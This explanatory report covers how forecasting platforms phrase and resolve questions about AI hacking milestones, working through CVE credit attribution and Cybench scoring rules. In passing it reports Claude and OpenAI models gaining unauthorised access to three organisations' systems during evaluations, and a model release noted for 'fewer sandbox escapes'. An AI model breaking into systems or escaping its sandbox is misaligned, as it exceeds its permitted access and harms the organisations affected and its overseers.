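# How forecasting platforms have worded and resolved questions on AI hacking milestones

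## How a forecasting question is written, and which hacking milestones it may name

Forecasting platforms are websites where people estimate the probability of future events and later learn how accurate they were. Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative have all carried questions about when an AI system will reach a hacking milestone, such as finding a previously unknown software flaw, winning a hacking contest, or topping the rankings of people who report flaws for money. Researchers and policymakers can use these forecasts to roughly gauge how fast the technology is advancing.

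How much they can learn from such a probability depends on the rule for what counts as a Yes. Two questions with nearly the same title can have opposite answers if one depends on who gets credit for a discovery and the other on a benchmark score. Other hacking questions depend on a rank, a count of published flaws, a company's rating of its own model, or a report of an incident.

### The parts of a question

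In an invented example, the question's title is *Will an AI system find a critical flaw in a major web browser during 2027?* Some people will forecast after reading only the title. The background follows, with a paragraph or two of context, and then the resolution criteria, the written rules that determine which facts make the question resolve Yes, No or to a number. In this example, the question resolves Yes if the maker of Chrome, Safari or Firefox publishes a security notice in 2027 that names an AI system as the finder of a flaw the maker rates critical. The notices are the resolution source, and the person or body who reads them and declares the answer is the resolver.

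Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give the fullest account of how these parts should fit together. Writers should define their terms pedantically, work out in advance how borderline cases resolve, and name a fallback in case the source stops publishing. They can put the finer details in a fine print section, but the title must not mislead readers about when or how the question might resolve. The guidelines also borrow a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who read the question could say definitively whether the criteria had been met. "Will AI become a dangerous hacker?" fails this test. The browser question mostly passes, though it may be unclear whether a notice that thanks "a researcher using Claude" names an AI system.

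Metaculus treats a question's resolution criteria as something close to a legal contract and follows them where they conflict with the background. The writer also has to decide how the question uses its source. The question can resolve on what a named body publishes, even if that is wrong, or on what actually happened, with the body's publications as a proxy. Metaculus administrators will replace a defunct source with the nearest equivalent unless the question's text rules that out.

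A question's open date is when forecasting starts, and Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the text after that. The close date is when forecasting stops. The resolution date is only an estimate of when the answer will be known, so the criteria have to state both the start and the end of the period that counts. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already added one before the question opened, which the author did not know, and the question ended without a Yes or a No. Questions about AI hacking run the same risk because many of the obvious firsts have already happened.

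Two Metaculus rules particularly affect questions about hacking. Administrators will normally reject a question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so it is easier to get a question accepted if it relies on published scores, lists or rankings than if it needs an investigation. The platform also avoids questions that would reward someone for committing a crime to change the answer, or that would spread hazardous information, and it gives technical vulnerabilities as an example of such information.

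### Who writes and who decides

On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question. Moderators edit the proposals and choose which to publish, but only administrators can resolve questions. For a few unusually important questions, the criteria assign the decision to a Resolution Council of one or more named people. Forecasters enter probabilities rather than trade, and the site combines these into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Nobody gets a score in either case. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%.

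Manifold is a market that runs on a play currency called mana. Each share pays 1 mana if it turns out right, so a price of 75% means that traders will pay up to 0.75 mana for a share. Whoever creates a question also resolves it, and Manifold lets creators use their own judgement and bet on their own markets. Moderators step in in exceptional cases, but under their rules a creator's reading stands if it is defensible, "even if poorly". They correct a resolution only when everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria. Moderators and staff also handle annulment, which Manifold calls resolving N/A.

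Creator resolution lets people ask things no administrator could look up, such as whether the creator will enjoy a film, but traders have to guess how one person will read a sentence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, is about this problem. One commenter there suggested a compromise, with a core of markets that have strict criteria and a long tail of looser ones. Loose criteria matter a good deal for hacking questions, because reasonable people disagree about what words like "find", "autonomously" and "AI system" mean.

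The RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote and resolved its own questions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and the policymakers they support sent in topics, which staff broke down into questions narrow enough to forecast. According to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the team often cited an established database as the source but kept "sole discretion" over the answer. Forecasters could request a clarification, which is a statement, made after a question opens, of how the resolver will interpret the criteria. The programme has since ended, and its archive lists 409 published questions, of which staff scored 298.

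### Why a price is not the probability of the event

The author of *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question as misaligned when its letter departs from its spirit. The opposite accident also has a name: *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" among the ways a technical question can miss the uncertainty its writer had in mind. Both feed what one can call resolution risk, the chance that a question resolves differently from what its title leads readers to expect. A standard identity from probability theory shows how this risk enters a forecast:

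P(Yes) = P(event) × P(Yes | event) + P(no event) × P(Yes | no event)

The "event" is whatever the title describes, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term covers cases where the event happens and the resolver agrees that it did. The second covers cases where it doesn't happen but the question resolves Yes anyway.

Go back to the browser question. AI systems have already found serious browser flaws, so traders might put the chance of another in 2027 at 97%. But browser makers may well thank the person or company that ran the AI and leave the AI out. Say that traders give only even odds that a notice will name the system, and a 2% chance of a mistaken Yes if no such discovery takes place. Then

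0.97 × 0.50 + 0.03 × 0.02 ≈ 0.49

and the market trades at 49%. A reader who sees only the title will conclude that traders consider AI browser hacking a coin flip. In fact they consider it nearly certain, and the coin flip is about the wording of a thank-you note.

Now suppose the creator clarifies that a notice will count if it names a researcher who has publicly said that an AI found the flaw. Traders raise their estimate of the chance that the question resolves Yes if the event happens from 50% to 95%, and the price jumps to 92%, even though nothing about AI has changed. An outsider can't work out the formula's three unknowns from the price alone. Traders' comments help, and so do other questions about the same event with different criteria.

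When an event is unlikely, false alarms can account for most of the price. For example, a question might cover an event with a 10% chance of happening and accept any newspaper report as proof. If the question would resolve Yes 90% of the time when the event happened, and 20% of the time when it didn't, because of hype or error, the price should be (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.2), or 27%, with two thirds of that coming from false alarms.

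When Manifold annuls a market, it returns everyone's stake, so traders have no reason to account for that possibility. The price is therefore the chance of a Yes provided that nobody annuls the market.

### The security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the input or code that uses it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating finding vulnerabilities with developing exploits, since an AI can be much better at one than at the other. A question about "hacking" is ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two it means.

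Below, "zero-day" means a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, which is also how Fortune (2026) uses the term. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses it more narrowly, for vulnerabilities that somebody exploits before a patch exists. If an AI finds a flaw and its operators quietly report it, the flaw was a zero-day only in the broader sense.

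A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is an entry in the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability a number. Records appeal to question writers because they are easy to count. However, they appear some time after discovery, so a flaw that an AI finds in December may not be listed until the following year.

Capture the flag, or CTF, is a hacking contest in which entrants break into prepared targets to retrieve hidden strings, the "flags". Schneier's *Robot Hacking Games* (2022) traces these contests to hacker gatherings in the mid-1990s and describes the live version, in which teams attack one another's machines while defending their own. AI researchers have also turned CTF tasks into benchmarks, where a model works alone through a fixed set of puzzles. Winning a contest is therefore a different achievement from scoring well on a benchmark, though both are called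 CTF.

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. Platforms such as HackerOne run these programmes for many organisations and rank the people who submit reports. IAPS notes that open-source maintainers often offer small bounties or none. So a ranking probably reflects work on the software of organisations that pay, which is only part of the software that matters.

### The milestones so far

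| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2016 | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, holds the Cyber Grand Challenge for automated hacking systems. Mayhem, from Carnegie Mellon researchers, beats six other finalists, then comes last overall against human teams (Schneier). |
| 2024 | Google's Project Zero team reports the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model (IAPS). |
| June 2025 | An autonomous tester built by the company XBOW reaches first place on HackerOne's United States leaderboard. |
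| February 2026 | Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has found over 500 zero-days in open-source software (Fortune). |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits access to selected organisations (IAPS). |

Whether the 2024 entry is a "first" depends on what counts as AI. In 2016, Mayhem and its rivals spent ten hours finding and patching flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, but none of the teams used modern machine learning, and the organisers had written the software for the event. Google made its discovery in the same year it introduced Big Sleep, a bug-finding agent that SC Media mentions among the industry's early efforts. People could have disagreed about how to resolve a question written in 2015 that asked "Will an AI find an unknown vulnerability by 2020?"

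Such arguments are now mostly about history. IAPS notes that through most of 2025 people reported AI-discovered vulnerabilities in single or double digits. When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented the new model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic had already counted thousands of high- and critical-severity finds, with flaws in every major operating system and browser. By May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026).

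AI systems can also complete an entire attack. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Epoch AI adds that the version Anthropic gave to its partners also completed the institute's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and that the model solves nearly all of Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level CTF tasks.

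Some of this has happened outside simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, days after OpenAI reported a similar break-in by its own models. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains built with an unreleased model. One takes over Chrome after a single click, another takes over Linux with no click, and the others attack Safari, Android's lock screen and Windows. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that it was even better at finding bugs.

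How much of the surge in discoveries comes from better models is still disputed. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but is less sure about finding flaws, because Anthropic also put up to $100 million of usage credits into the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Forecasters therefore have to predict budgets as well as abilities when a question asks how many flaws AI will find next year. AI has already found unknown flaws, so if a question asks only whether it can, the one remaining uncertainty is how the resolver will read the criteria.

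## Questions on whether an AI has found a new vulnerability

Resolving a question about discovery requires public evidence of who or what found the flaw, and the obvious evidence is a credit. When somebody reports a flaw, the software's maker often thanks them by name in a security notice, and the flaw's CVE record can name them too. Manifold's *Will an AI agent autonomously discover and report a novel security vulnerability*, which runs to the end of 2026, relies on such a credit. Its criteria are short, and nearly every line of them is hard to apply to real cases.

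### What the market asks for

The market resolves Yes if, before 1 January 2027, a "CVE report" credits an AI agent with autonomously discovering a novel vulnerability. The flaw must have a CVE number and affect a real deployed system, not a capture-the-flag target or a deliberately vulnerable application. The AI must have found it through its "own analysis" rather than only assisting a human.

Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes. A fuzzer with AI added counts if it does "novel reasoning about attack surfaces", meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach. Automated scanners without AI reasoning don't count, and neither do AI coding assistants or tools that look for known patterns.

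Anyone can check whether a flaw has a CVE number, but the other conditions are harder to apply. "CVE report", for example, isn't a standard term. It could mean the entry in the CVE catalogue, the maker's security notice, or the report that the finder sent in, and the credits in these don't always match. In the title, the agent must also "report" the flaw, but the criteria don't require this.

The fuzzer rule is also vague, because the criteria don't define "novel reasoning". In a comment, the market's creator mentioned OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a Google project in which language models write the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it tests. If one of those programs leads to a crash, the model chose which code to test, but an ordinary fuzzer found the crash. Traders have to guess whether the model's choice would qualify.

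### The clarification and the price

The creator is an AI agent that calls itself Terminator2 in the description of another market and trades on Manifold with its own portfolio. It first put the chance of a Yes at about 55%, with the "attribution threshold" as the main obstacle, and later bought Yes shares at 49%. In a comment on the purchase, it argued that the hard part was getting people to credit the AI as the discoverer rather than call it a human researcher's tool, not finding bugs. Terminator2 expected people to give the AI credit eventually, because an AI discoverer makes for a better paper.

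A trader replied by asking whether a flaw would count if the AI wasn't officially the discoverer but the human who reported it stated clearly that the agent had found it. The trader also asked whether it would matter whether that statement appeared in the official report or only in a blog or social media post.

The clarification of 14 February 2026 answered most of this. The market would resolve Yes if an AI agent "demonstrably did the core discovery work", even if a human filed the CVE report. A blog post or paper documenting the agent's role would be enough. The creator dismissed the credit in the CVE as "bureaucratic attribution". The clarification didn't mention social media posts. Manifold labels the text as an AI summary of the creator's comment, so traders who read only the criteria are relying on a paraphrase.

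Under the original wording, a Yes depended on what a software maker or a CVE issuer wrote, but after the clarification, the company that built the AI could supply the evidence in a post on its own website. The flaw presumably still needs a CVE number, since the question's creator didn't waive that requirement.

By April 2026 the price was 90%. A June listing on Accrue showed the market still open at that price, with 17 traders. Some of the rise probably came from the clarification, as in the invented browser question, but Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview and the thousands of vulnerabilities it had found in April. The price also reflects the opinions of very few people, who had traded about 920 mana in total, including 213 in a single purchase of Yes.

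### What the credit field records

In the format that the CVE Program publishes, a CVE record has a credits field that can name people, organisations or tools, and each entry can have a type. A "finder" identifies the vulnerability, a "reporter" passes it on, and a "tool" is anything used in the discovery. GitHub's *Security advisories now have multiple types of credits* (2023) explains that the code-hosting site adopted the same types for its own notices. GitHub automatically labels whoever submits a private report as the reporter.

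In theory, an issuer can make the distinction this market needs by listing the AI as a finder if the AI did the work, or as a tool if a human did. But the credits field and the credit type are both optional, the name is free text, and the format has no field for how much the AI did by itself. A resolver who required a credit for *autonomous* discovery would therefore depend on the issuer having added that word.

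Issuers have used the field in different ways. Google issued the CVE number for a flaw that its agent Big Sleep found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. CVE Program's *CVE-2025-59729* (2025) lists "Google Big Sleep" as the only finder. Google also issued the number for a flaw in SQLite, a database engine, but CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". FreeBSD, an operating system project, chose "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" for the flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026). Each of these credits is a single "finder" entry, and none of the three records has a "tool" entry, even where the wording describes the AI as a tool.

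The answer for the FreeBSD flaw could also depend on which document a resolver treats as the "CVE report", even if the resolver reads each one correctly. In its security notice, FreeBSD (2026) repeated the credit to Carlini "using Claude". In *rpcsec_gss*, markj (2026), the developer who fixed the code, named only Carlini as the reporter, which may well be accurate, since a human can report what an AI found. Anthropic also has a page for the flaw among its findings, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*.

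CVE records often credit nobody. In August 2025 Google published a record for a critical flaw in Chrome, GCVE's *CVE-2025-9478* (2025), with nobody in the credits field. Big Sleep had discovered the flaw on 11 August, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9478*, which cites Chrome's release notes. Anyone who searched only the CVE catalogue for AI discoveries would have missed it.

Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, measured how often vulnerability records leave out credits. Of 4,889 records published in a two-week window, 46.9% had credits. GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project left the credit field empty in all 1,424 records they issued, while WPScan, which covers flaws in WordPress, filled it in for all 342 of its records. GitHub does collect the names. Syed found 238 GitHub records that had no credits even though the linked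 notice publicly credited somebody.

The US National Vulnerability Database, which republishes CVE records, has no credits field. Syed traced 43 CVE records that had credits and found that none of the database's copies included them. If a question named this database as its resolution source, the person resolving it would never find a credit there, no matter who discovered the vulnerability.

In a reply that Syed quotes, the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman gave one reason for the empty fields: trying to fill them in leads to squabbling. Because of these gaps, a market that relies on credits depends partly on which software the AI examines. A credit is likely for a minor flaw in a WordPress plugin but unlikely for a serious one in Linux or Windows.

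AI companies may also be allowed to write more of the credits themselves. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which they could issue CVE numbers for flaws they find in other people's software. If the software's maker doesn't issue its own numbers, the AI company could publish a record after 72 hours if nobody else had. The pilot requires a human to validate the finds, so if "autonomously" meant that no human took part at any stage, no discovery published through this route could meet the market's criteria.

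### Six discoveries under both wordings

The table applies the original and clarified criteria to six real discoveries. It does not account for the market's opening date, which raises a separate problem.

| Discovery | Original wording | After the clarification |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite flaw, Big Sleep, October 2024 | No: Google's announcement gives no CVE number | No, for the same reason |
| SQLite flaw, Big Sleep, July 2025 | Probably No: the CVE credit is for "assistance" | Probably Yes |
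| FFmpeg flaw, Big Sleep, October 2025 | Yes, unless the credit must include the word "autonomously" | Yes, given evidence of the agent's role |
| Twelve OpenSSL flaws, AISLE's system, January 2026 | Depends on whose name is in the credits | Yes |
| FreeBSD flaw, Claude, March 2026 | Unclear: the finder is a person "using Claude" | Probably Yes |
| Linux flaws, Claude Code, reported April 2026 | Probably No: Linux leaves the credits field empty | Probably Yes, if they have CVE numbers |

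The 2024 discovery, which IAPS treats as the first of its kind, fails the simplest condition. Google Project Zero (2024) describes how the agent's developers collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and asked the agent to look for related problems that might remain. In the successful run, the agent read one change and produced a hypothesis about what could go wrong. Its first test failed because a component was missing, so it switched to a different part of SQLite and eventually wrote a one-line query that crashed the program. The developers then tried to find the same flaw with a fuzzer, which had not found it after 150 hours of processor time.

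That is about as clear a case of an AI's "own analysis" as one could expect from 2024. But SQLite's maintainers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release. The announcement includes no CVE number, and one could argue that unreleased code is not a "deployed system". A strict resolver might also apply the exclusion of "known-pattern tools", since the agent started from earlier changes to the code. That seems a stretch, because the flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent started from.

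The 2025 SQLite flaw does have a CVE number, but accounts of who found it differ. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Big Sleep discovered it, and SecurityWeek attributes the same account to a Google blog post. In the CVE record, though, Google credited a human assisted by Big Sleep, and the market rules out an AI that "just assisted a human". The clarification gives the blog post priority over the CVE record, so it probably changes the answer for this flaw from No to Yes, even though the record is the more formal of Google's two statements.

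It is also unclear whether the flaw in this case was "novel", a word the criteria don't define. Google said it had thwarted attackers' efforts to exploit the flaw, so the attackers apparently already knew about it. It could still be a zero-day, but it wouldn't qualify if "novel" means that nobody, including attackers, knew about it.

The FFmpeg flaw fits the original wording best because it has a CVE number and an AI was its sole finder. Google scored its severity at only 5.7 out of 10, and it affects the code that reads one video format. The market has no minimum severity, so the flaw counts as much as a more serious one would.

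FFmpeg's maintainers have objected to another of Big Sleep's finds, a flaw in the code for decoding a 1995 video game. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, they called it "CVE slop" and asked whether large companies should be reporting flaws in volunteers' code without supplying fixes. Taken literally, the criteria probably count the decoder as part of a real deployed system, since the code is part of FFmpeg and nobody planted the flaw for practice. But readers of the market's title probably expect something more consequential.

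Google both built Big Sleep and wrote the FFmpeg credit, so a sceptic might want confirmation from another company. Four weeks later, Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.1 and iPadOS 26.1* (2025) credited "Google Big Sleep", and no human, for at least five flaws in WebKit, the engine inside Safari. This is a security notice and not a CVE record, so it counts only if a "CVE report" can be a notice. It is better evidence than the FFmpeg record that a company other than Google was prepared to name an AI as a discoverer.

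OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, published twelve new vulnerabilities on 27 January 2026. The security firm AISLE wrote in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) that its AI system had found them all. A human researcher also reported one of them, 33 days after AISLE. According to the firm, humans choose the targets and oversee the system, but "don't perform the vulnerability discovery". This almost exactly meets the test that Terminator2 announced 18 days later. The original wording is stricter, because OpenSSL could have credited the firm's employees without mentioning their software.

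One of the market's traders raised the Linux case by posting a link to a video as evidence. A Hacker News thread about the discovery confirms that the video is a talk by Carlini, an Anthropic researcher. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), Carlini used Claude Code to find five vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including one that had been there since 2003.

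Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a simple script that goes through the kernel's source files one at a time and starts Claude Code on each. Carlini told the model that it was playing in a CTF, asked it to find a vulnerability, and offered the current file as a hint. He decided what to search and in what order, but didn't tell the model what kind of flaw to look for or where in the file it might be.

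Two of the market's exclusions could apply here. It doesn't count CTFs, and the model had been told that it was in one, but this shouldn't matter because the code was the real Linux kernel. The exclusion of "AI coding assistants" is more of a problem, since Claude Code is one. Terminator2 presumably meant tools that suggest code while a programmer works, but the criteria don't specify this, and the same product can now both suggest code and find vulnerabilities.

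People were involved in all of these discoveries. Google's developers selected the code changes, AISLE's staff pick targets and review some of the results, and Carlini had hundreds more crashes that a human still had to validate. All of the finds would fail if any human involvement disqualified them, but if the AI only had to spot the flaw, they would all pass, apart from the questions about CVE numbers and about how much Stolyarov did. Terminator2's phrase "core discovery work" supports the second reading. It is the most useful part of the clarification because it concerns one particular step, and people can usually tell from a written account of the work who did that step.

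### A credit that may already have been enough

The criteria have a deadline but no start date. Google published the FFmpeg record on 6 October 2025, more than four months before the clarification and probably before the market opened. Read literally, "before January 1, 2027" includes that date, so the criteria for Yes may already have been met when the market opened.

When Terminator2 bought at 49%, it argued that the uncertainty was whether anyone would credit an AI as the discoverer. Google and Apple had already done so, but the traders' comments don't mention either case. The one trader who offered evidence cited the Linux talk, which fits the original wording less well than the FFmpeg record does.

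The creator could reasonably ask instead for a credit dated after the market opened, since "Will an AI agent discover" normally refers to the future and people who trade at 49% clearly don't believe that the answer is already known. Metaculus had the same problem with its Facebook question. Here a trader has to predict whether Terminator2 would accept an old credit, ask for a new one or seek an annulment.

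The choice may not matter much in the end. AI systems found so many flaws in 2026 that a suitable credit, or at least a suitable blog post, was very likely to appear before the deadline. It does matter for reading the earlier price. If the event in the title had already happened, the probability of the event was 1, and the formula for resolution risk reduces to

P(Yes) = P(Yes | event)

At 49%, the market then gave about even odds on how Terminator2 would interpret its own criteria. Traders may have believed they were forecasting the first discovery credited to an AI, but Google had already published one by then.

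### Other wordings on Manifold

Another market has more detailed criteria for what counts as an AI's own work. Manifold's *Will GPT-5.3-Codex (or successor) independently fix a critical security vulnerability* asks whether OpenAI's coding model will find and repair a flaw in its own code or training infrastructure by 1 July 2026. Here too the model must detect the flaw through its "own analysis", but it also can't have learned of the flaw from an outside security report or a human. It must then write and apply a fix without human direction. These conditions make it easier for a resolver to reject a case than "own analysis" alone would.

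The market also sets a minimum severity. The flaw must either score at least 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale or allow one of several kinds of attack, such as running code remotely or stealing data. The FFmpeg flaw, at 5.7, would fall well short of 9.0. The second condition admits less severe flaws, because one that lets an attacker gain extra privileges can score below 9.0.

This market lacks evidence that outsiders could check. The code and infrastructure belong to OpenAI, so traders would probably learn of a success only if the company announced it. The company would also have to disclose a critical flaw in its own systems and explain that no employee had helped to fix it. Five traders had the price at 10% while the market was open. That low price may partly reflect doubts about the model and partly the slim chance of such an announcement. The CVE market has looser conditions,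 but anyone can quickly look up the FFmpeg credit.

A question can also avoid depending on who discovered a vulnerability or got credit for it. Manifold's *Stephen Casper* market is about whether a system with cyber capabilities comparable to those of Mythos will be widely available by the end of 2026. It resolves based on recognition by experts, benchmarks or industry consensus. This avoids the argument over whether Claude or Carlini found a flaw, but the resolver has to decide when enough experts agree.

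## Questions on capture-the-flag benchmark scores

A program checks a model's answers on a benchmark and somebody publishes a percentage, so nobody has to decide who deserves credit for a discovery. In late 2024 the organisers of a forecasting survey asked, "What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?", and Manifold and Metaculus carried the same question. Its rules were much more detailed than those of the market on credit for a discovery, but they still allowed several different answers.

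### What a Cybench score measures

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional-level CTF contests: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. The tasks include breaking encryption, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

In each task, the model gets a short instruction, some files and sometimes a server to attack. It types a command on a Linux machine, reads the output, and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. One HKCert task has a login page that asks for a one-time password. The files show that the username and password are both "admin", and a bug in the code lets a visitor skip the one-time password by sending the wrong type of value. The model has to find both weaknesses, use them together to get the flag, and submit it. It scores 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else.

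The benchmark also has a guided mode, which leads the model through a task with smaller questions, such as which file contains the bug. A model that answers four out of five correctly scores 0.8 for that task. The forecasting question uses the unguided mode, according to Epoch AI. Manifold's criteria don't specify a mode, although the phrase "tasks solved" suggests the unguided one.

Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task in the original contest. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without guidance, none of the eight models they tested in 2024 solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a working solution for every task, so a score of 100% is possible.

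### The rules and the reasons for them

The question comes from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters gave a percentage, while Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* divided the possible scores into six options.

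The organisers tied the question to the 40 tasks in the original paper. Cybench was designed to grow, and adding harder tasks during 2025 could have lowered the best score even as the models improved.

Under the criteria, an AI system can use any tools or supporting software as long as it has no systematic unfair advantage over the human contestants, such as internet access they didn't have. Internet access could affect the result, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with web search than with the standard setup when Zhang and colleagues tested both. Manifold copied the rule from the survey, including a reference to "the humans described in the Human Performance section", but left out that section.

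The criteria also allow up to ten attempts at each task, a scoring rule known as pass@10. Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Extra attempts don't help with tasks it always or never solves, so their effect on the total score depends on how many tasks it solves only some of the time. Suppose a model always solves 29 of the 40 tasks, solves seven of them one time in five, and never solves the other four. It would score 76% with one attempt per task and 88% with ten, which fall under different options on Manifold.

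The organisers made what they call a judgement call to allow ten attempts, because human teams can usually submit more than one flag, sometimes with a waiting period or a points penalty, but rarely an unlimited number. For SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark in the survey, they accepted only one attempt, because a software engineer can't normally check a bug fix against the hidden tests that determine the score. They therefore excluded OpenAI's o3 result of 71.7%, which was the best of five attempts. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, they accepted the best of 128 attempts because the total cost was still below that of paying humans.

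Pass@10 testing only roughly matches contest rules. A human team that submits a wrong flag can keep working with everything it has learned. In a typical pass@10 test, the model starts over on each attempt, which is more like entering ten teams and keeping the best result. That helps a model whose first idea is often wrong, but it prevents the model from building on its earlier attempts.

### Cost, contamination and the source

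The computing power for a task must cost no more than the wages of a human who could do it equally well. Otherwise a company could get a high score by running thousands of copies of a model, and the score would be weak evidence that AI was a practical substitute for a hacker.

The criteria don't set a wage or specify whether "a human" means one person or a team. If a contest team had five members who each charged $100 an hour, the limit on computing would be about $17 for the quickest task, which took 2 minutes, and about $12,450 for the slowest. Ten attempts at the quickest task could then cost at most $1.67 each. For comparison, *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Anthropic spent about $1.50 per attempt running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a different security benchmark. So the limit may matter for the easy tasks but hardly at all for the difficult ones.

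A resolver can apply the rule only if someone publishes the costs. OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark in the same survey, but Binksmith and colleagues marked the score as unconfirmed because they had to estimate what o3 and human mathematicians would cost. Anthropic's reports on Cybench give scores and numbers of trials but no cost per task.

The contamination rule covers models that were trained on the answers. If there is evidence that this substantially raised a score, the score "will be accordingly adjusted or disqualified". Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by choosing recent tasks, nearly half of them from after December 2023, when the training data for most of the models they tested ended. But they put the benchmark's code and data online in 2024, so a new model in late 2025 could easily have been trained on the tasks and their solutions.

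A resolver would probably struggle to enforce this rule. Outsiders rarely know what is in a company's training data, and the criteria include no threshold for a substantial increase and no method of adjusting for one. AI Digest evidently made no adjustment, since its final figure is the same as the one Anthropic published.

Manifold's market names AI Digest as its resolution source. Other sites list different scores for the same model, so a market that accepted any published score would have left traders to argue over which to use. TakeOverBench, which tracks benchmarks related to AI takeover, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 55%, while Anthropic reported about 60% with one attempt and 76.5% with ten. Choosing AI Digest also moved most of the hard decisions to the survey's organisers, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was in charge of those decisions.

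### What forecasters expected

The survey's median forecast was 62%, and the question resolved at 82%. Of the survey's five benchmarks, this was the one on which forecasters most clearly underestimated progress. Yet Epoch AI notes that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

The survey's forecasters started from an outdated number. The survey gave the best existing score as 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. A forecast of 62% is 27 points above 35% but only 17 above 45%.

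After reading respondents' few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suggests two other causes. Some respondents relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, which might attract scrutiny. That second argument is more about resolution than capability, because if a company had reached 90% and told nobody, the question would have resolved on a lower public score. In fact, Anthropic published its results with each major model.

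In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) made a better prediction under the same rules on attempts and cost. Dean, who also worked on the survey, fitted an S-shaped curve to earlier scores and forecast that the leading American company's best *internal* model would score 80% by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026. That model might be ahead of anything public, so the forecast would have been much harder to resolve than the survey's question. Other staff at the AI Futures Project also forecast Cybench scores well, according to its announcement of the next survey.

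Traders on Manifold's cash version, which the company closed early in February 2025, were more optimistic than the survey's respondents. The final prices were:

| Option | Price |
|---|---|
| 100% (40 tasks) | 19% |
| 87.5% to 97.5% (35–39 tasks) | 23% |
| 75% to 85% (30–34 tasks) | 20% |
| 62.5% to 72.5% (25–29 tasks) | 17% |
| 50% to 60% (20–24 tasks) | 9% |
| 47.5% or less (0–19 tasks) | 12% |

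The top three options had a combined 62% chance, so these traders thought a score of at least 75% was more likely than not. But there were only seven traders, and they could take into account the announcement of o3, which came partway through the survey. On Metaculus, nine forecasters ended up with an estimate of 82.6%, so close to the outcome that some of them had probably seen Anthropic's result first.

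### The missing task

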